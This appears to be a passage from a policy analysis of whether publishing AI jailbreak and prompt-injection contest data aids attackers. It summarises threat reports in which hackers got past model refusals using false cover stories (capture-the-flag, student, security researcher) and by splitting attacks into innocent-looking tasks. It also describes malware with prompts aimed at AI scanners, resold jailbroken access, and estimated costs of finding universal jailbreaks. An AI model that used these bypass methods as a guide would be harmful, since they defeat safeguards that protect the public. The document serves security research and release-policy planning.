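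One group tried two of these prompts. It used the first to ask for code to help turn a text file into a program. Gemini wrote code for a routine conversion between two text formats, then refused to write the same code in another programming language. The group used the second to ask for a tool to flood a website with traffic, and gave up when Gemini refused. Other hackers reworded or resent their requests, which also failed.

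This is the most direct evidence on what happens when real attackers use published strings. It is reassuring, but it covers only one company's closed model and only hackers whom Google had already identified. Analysts would have been less likely to notice a jailbreak that worked so well that the conversation looked innocent.

### Cover stories instead of published strings

In Google's later reports, the tricks are mostly cover stories that hackers could have made up themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini refused at first, but helped when the hacker claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people practice hacking. The hacker later used the same story to get help with phishing and with breaking into other software. The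 hacker was only pretending to be in a contest, and there is no sign that they took anything from a contest's data.

The February and May 2026 editions of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describe more cases of this kind. The names in the table are security companies' labels for hacking groups and malware.

| Attacker | Reported | Trick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMP.Zagros (Iran) | November 2025 | Claimed to be a student or to be writing a paper | Met refusals; also pasted in code that revealed its own server address and encryption key |
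| APT31 (China) | February 2026 | Claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool | Automated part of its search for weaknesses in US targets |
| UNC795 (China) | February 2026 | No particular trick reported | Gemini refused the forbidden requests |
| UNC2814 | May 2026 | Told Gemini to act as a security expert | Used Gemini in research on flaws in routers and other devices |
| PROMPTSPY (Android malware) | May 2026 | Gave Gemini a harmless role, then asked where to tap on the screen | Designed to operate a victim's phone |

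Anthropic and OpenAI have described similar methods. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The group claimed to work for a legitimate security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. OpenAI reported a month earlier that Russian-speaking criminals had been refused when they asked for malware outright, so they requested harmless-looking pieces of code instead.

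Splitting up a task can make a jailbreak unnecessary. Google found malware called HONESTCUE that prompts Gemini for short programs, such as one that downloads a file and runs it. Google's analysts doubt that the request would seem malicious to anyone who didn't know its purpose. Attackers can also choose a different model. APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used malware in Ukraine that simply prompted an open-weight Qwen model for commands to collect system information and copy documents, then used the commands it got back. Even beginners may not need clever prompts. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on one who used very simple ones.

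These cases suggest that hackers who want help with code have had little use for a contest's winning strings. They can easily invent a job title instead, and the developer will not have seen it on a public list.

### Attackers who did use public material

Two cases come closer to what contest organizers worry about. The first is FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program that gives an attacker remote control of a hacked computer. Its code contains prompts meant to stop AI security tools from detecting or analyzing it, and Google has seen attackers use it in real operations. So attackers do run published injections, at least when the injections come inside a program they want anyway. Google's finding shows only that attackers used the prompts, which may not have fooled any tool, but it still supports the earlier concern about contests that reward ready-to-use attack software.

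The second case involves WooYun, a Chinese platform that collected reports of software flaws between 2010 and 2016. Someone has since condensed more than 85,000 of these reports into a public add-on for Claude that gives the model examples of how experienced researchers find flaws. Google saw hackers experimenting with the add-on in 2026 but did not report that they had found anything with it.

WooYun is the nearest parallel to a contest corpus because it also collected many outside researchers' discoveries. Website owners have presumably fixed most of those flaws, but attackers are still interested in the reports as teaching material a decade later. This weakens an assumption behind the earlier inequality for publication, that an attack's harm ends when it stops working and only defenders keep learning from it. Attack data can also be used to train automated attackers.

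Google did not connect any of these cases to a safety contest. According to CTech, Google reported in September 2026 that another criminal group had pasted designs for biological and nuclear weapons into the comments in its malware so that AI scanners would refuse to inspect the code. It is unclear where the group got this method, which could easily have come from a contest that included guard models or from a criminal who had been refused by a chatbot once or twice.

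### Jailbreaks as a service

Some criminals buy access to a jailbroken model instead of looking for a jailbreak themselves. Sellers advertised Xanthorox as a private, custom-built AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts involved. Microsoft reported in February 2025 that a network it calls Storm-2139 had used stolen customer credentials to enter AI services and resold the access with instructions for making banned content, including sexual images of celebrities.

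Stolen accounts make these businesses harder to stop, because a seller who loses one can move to another. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that stealing access to paid AI services was among the trends in Google's September 2026 findings.

Customers of these services can already get a jailbroken model without technical skill, so publishing a contest's jailbreaks would add fewer new attackers than it seems. But if one seller downloads a better jailbreak from a published corpus, hundreds of customers could benefit, so the number of downloads would be a poor measure of misuse.

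### What was already public

A contest release should be judged by what it adds to the attacks people can already find. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. When they combined the prompts with forbidden questions, the five most effective worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

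The 240-day figure shows that a public jailbreak could remain unblocked by the developer for eight months. It doesn't measure active use, because a prompt can stay online long after people stop using it. Developers have become quicker since then, at least in some cases. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026 that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

Jailbreaks also spread slowly for online content. The first prompt in one large family appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after Reddit or Discord. More families of prompts appeared on websites from September 2023, and some of these sites offered a jailbreak and a model together as a service, as Xanthorox's sellers later did.

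Some people on Discord asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This suggests they expected published jailbreaks to stop working sooner, at least on closed models. If a contest releases a trick that a skilled attacker has kept private, the attacker may therefore lose the use of it sooner, while beginners gain a jailbreak that works for a while.

The public collections had rough success labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. People uploaded universal jailbreaks, the site's operators checked them briefly, and users voted for those that worked and against those that didn't. The site ranked prompts by total net votes, so a popular prompt could stay near the top after it stopped working, unless enough users changed their votes. Labels in a contest corpus are more reliable because someone tested each attack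 against a known model on a known date.

Lists like this were available, so HackAPrompt's organizers had good reason to think in 2023 that their data would add little. The comparison is less useful for LLMail-Inject or the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, because the websites with such lists collected jailbreaks, not indirect injections. Determining how much an injection corpus adds would require a similar survey of the injections already in circulation.

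### The cost of a new jailbreak

The value of a published jailbreak also depends on how cheaply an attacker could find another. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, estimated this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker on their team had chosen.

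The researchers tested whether each combination could get answers to dangerous requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried eight requests per field, then 24 for the combinations that did well, then all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
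|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | More than $14,000 each, if one exists |

The attacker in this estimate starts without a working jailbreak but does have public techniques. Most of the jailbreaks' components came from papers, code repositories and online communities. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. The researchers usually adapted the prompts they found, because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared ones. This fits with what Google saw in January 2025, when hackers pasted public prompts almost unchanged and failed, so those failures are weak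 evidence about what a more careful attacker could do with the same prompts.

The dollar figures are better for comparing models than as actual prices. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so someone starting from nothing would pay more. On the other hand, Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's answers, which cost more to run but can work better on well-defended models. Their automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the true number of successes may be higher.

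The gap between the random and expert results helps to show what a contest's success labels are worth. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert's main advantage was knowing which techniques tend to work, and an attacker could learn much of that from a labeled corpus. If the cost fell in proportion, finding a jailbreak for Grok would cost

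$58 × 6.3 / 77 ≈ $5.

That is a large proportional saving but only about $53. An expense of $53 will probably not deter someone prepared to commit a serious crime, so publishing another jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would give few extra attackers access to such software. Publication could still help people who lack the software or the patience to use it.

By contrast, even the expert found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a contest participant found a universal jailbreak for one of these models, publishing it would give attackers something that might otherwise cost them more than $14,000, or that they might never find by this method. Attacks on the best-defended models are therefore the most dangerous to publish, as the Arena's results on transfer also suggest.

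The time needed to jailbreak a model shows a similar spread. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, so organizers cannot assume an attack will stop working just because a more capable model comes out.

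FAR.AI was cautious with its own results, even though most of the techniques were public. It sent the full report to the leading developers before publication and removed details from the public version. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the full report. The public version includes a chart of which techniques helped most but identifies them only by number, which addresses the attention hazard discussed earlier.

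### Why misuse is hard to measure

Only the company that runs a closed model can normally see what people type into it. Google can search Gemini's logs for published jailbreaks, but outside researchers have to rely on the cases Google chooses to describe. An open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no logs for anyone else to search. Companies also rarely share the flaw reports they receive with each other, as Longpre and colleagues found, so two developers may not realize they have seen the same attack.

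Attackers often change what they copy. A developer can find exact copies of a published string with a simple search, but not reworded ones. A looser search will also find harmless users whose text is similar, including researchers testing the published data.

Even an exact match may not reveal the source, because contest participants and forum users borrow from each other. If the same text appears in HackAPrompt's data and in an older Reddit post, an investigator cannot tell which one the attacker read.

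The visible cases are also a biased sample. Developers may miss successful attacks more often than failed ones, because refusals attract their attention. But companies have little reason to publish a list of every failed attempt, and nobody else can count them. The public therefore cannot work out how often attackers who try a published jailbreak succeed.

Organizers and developers could measure the effect of publication directly. Suppose organizers have 1,000 attacks that they have judged safe to publish. They could release 500 of them, chosen at random, and hold back the other 500 for a year, keeping near-copies in the same half. Developers would then search the accounts they had banned for close matches to both halves. If they found 60 attacks from the published half and 10 from the other, publication would probably explain about 50 of the 60. The remaining 10 would be attacks that participants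 had shared themselves or that other people had invented independently.

This would work only for attacks that are fairly safe, and it would miss anyone using an open-weight model at home. But it would replace guesses about the number of extra attackers with a rough measurement, without requiring developers to reveal their users' conversations.

### What a lack of cases can show

Suppose a developer investigates 300 cases of misuse and finds that none involved an attack from a contest. A standard rule of thumb is that, when something has not happened in *n* independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is

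3 / 300 = 1%.

But this assumes that investigators would recognize every contest attack. If attackers' changes to the text meant that investigators recognized only one in five, the limit would be

1% / 0.2 = 5%.

If nobody compared the prompts with contest data, the 300 cases would show nothing about contests. A lack of known cases is stronger evidence when someone has searched for them thoroughly. The published reports mostly describe what attackers did and which company's model they used, and seldom describe where the attackers got their prompts.

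Even a good search that found no misuse would be evidence only about the past. Until recently, attackers had many easy alternatives to contest data. They still do on some models, but that may not last. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to groups of autonomous agents. Agents can try thousands of variations on a published attack, which few human attackers would have the patience to do.

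### Biological and cyber attacks

Organizers of contests with toy goals can reasonably publish first and watch for misuse. If someone adapts a HackAPrompt entry to get past a shop's chatbot, the damage is likely to be small, and organizers can use what they learn to plan the next release.

They cannot learn this way about biological weapons. The earlier example assumed that one misuse in 100,000 contributes to a billion-dollar catastrophe. If that is right, the chance of seeing 1,000 misuses without a catastrophe is

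0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Organizers should expect years without a disaster whether the risk is one in 100,000 or zero, so they have to judge these attacks by what the model could do for an attacker once its safeguards fail.

The amount an attacker can gain from a jailbreak has been increasing. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, which offered some reassurance, but Timm and colleagues cite recent research showing that this effect disappears as models become more capable. They did not check whether the answers in their own tests were accurate, so their counts measure how often safeguards failed, not how much an attacker would have gained.

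A published jailbreak may also matter more for biology than for most other subjects, because an attacker who wants biological help has fewer alternatives to a contest's winning attack. Hackers can often disguise a request as ordinary security work, but Timm and colleagues deliberately included biological requests that are hard to present as innocent. Safeguards are also stronger for biology. Davies reported that his team needed about 5 hours to get forbidden biological help, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models in FAR.AI's main comparison, had no universal jailbreaks for biology, even among the expert's choices.

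Cyber misuse is easier to study because it happens often and companies such as Google investigate it. Organizers can use that evidence, most of which so far describes attackers who managed without a contest's help. But it comes largely from models weaker than today's. AISI found that models first completed expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require ten or more years of experience, in 2025. Two years earlier, they could complete only tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. A record of little misuse on older models is a poor guide to the risk from a jailbreak that unlocks abilities attackers did not have before, and organizers should ask what else could give an attacker the same help.
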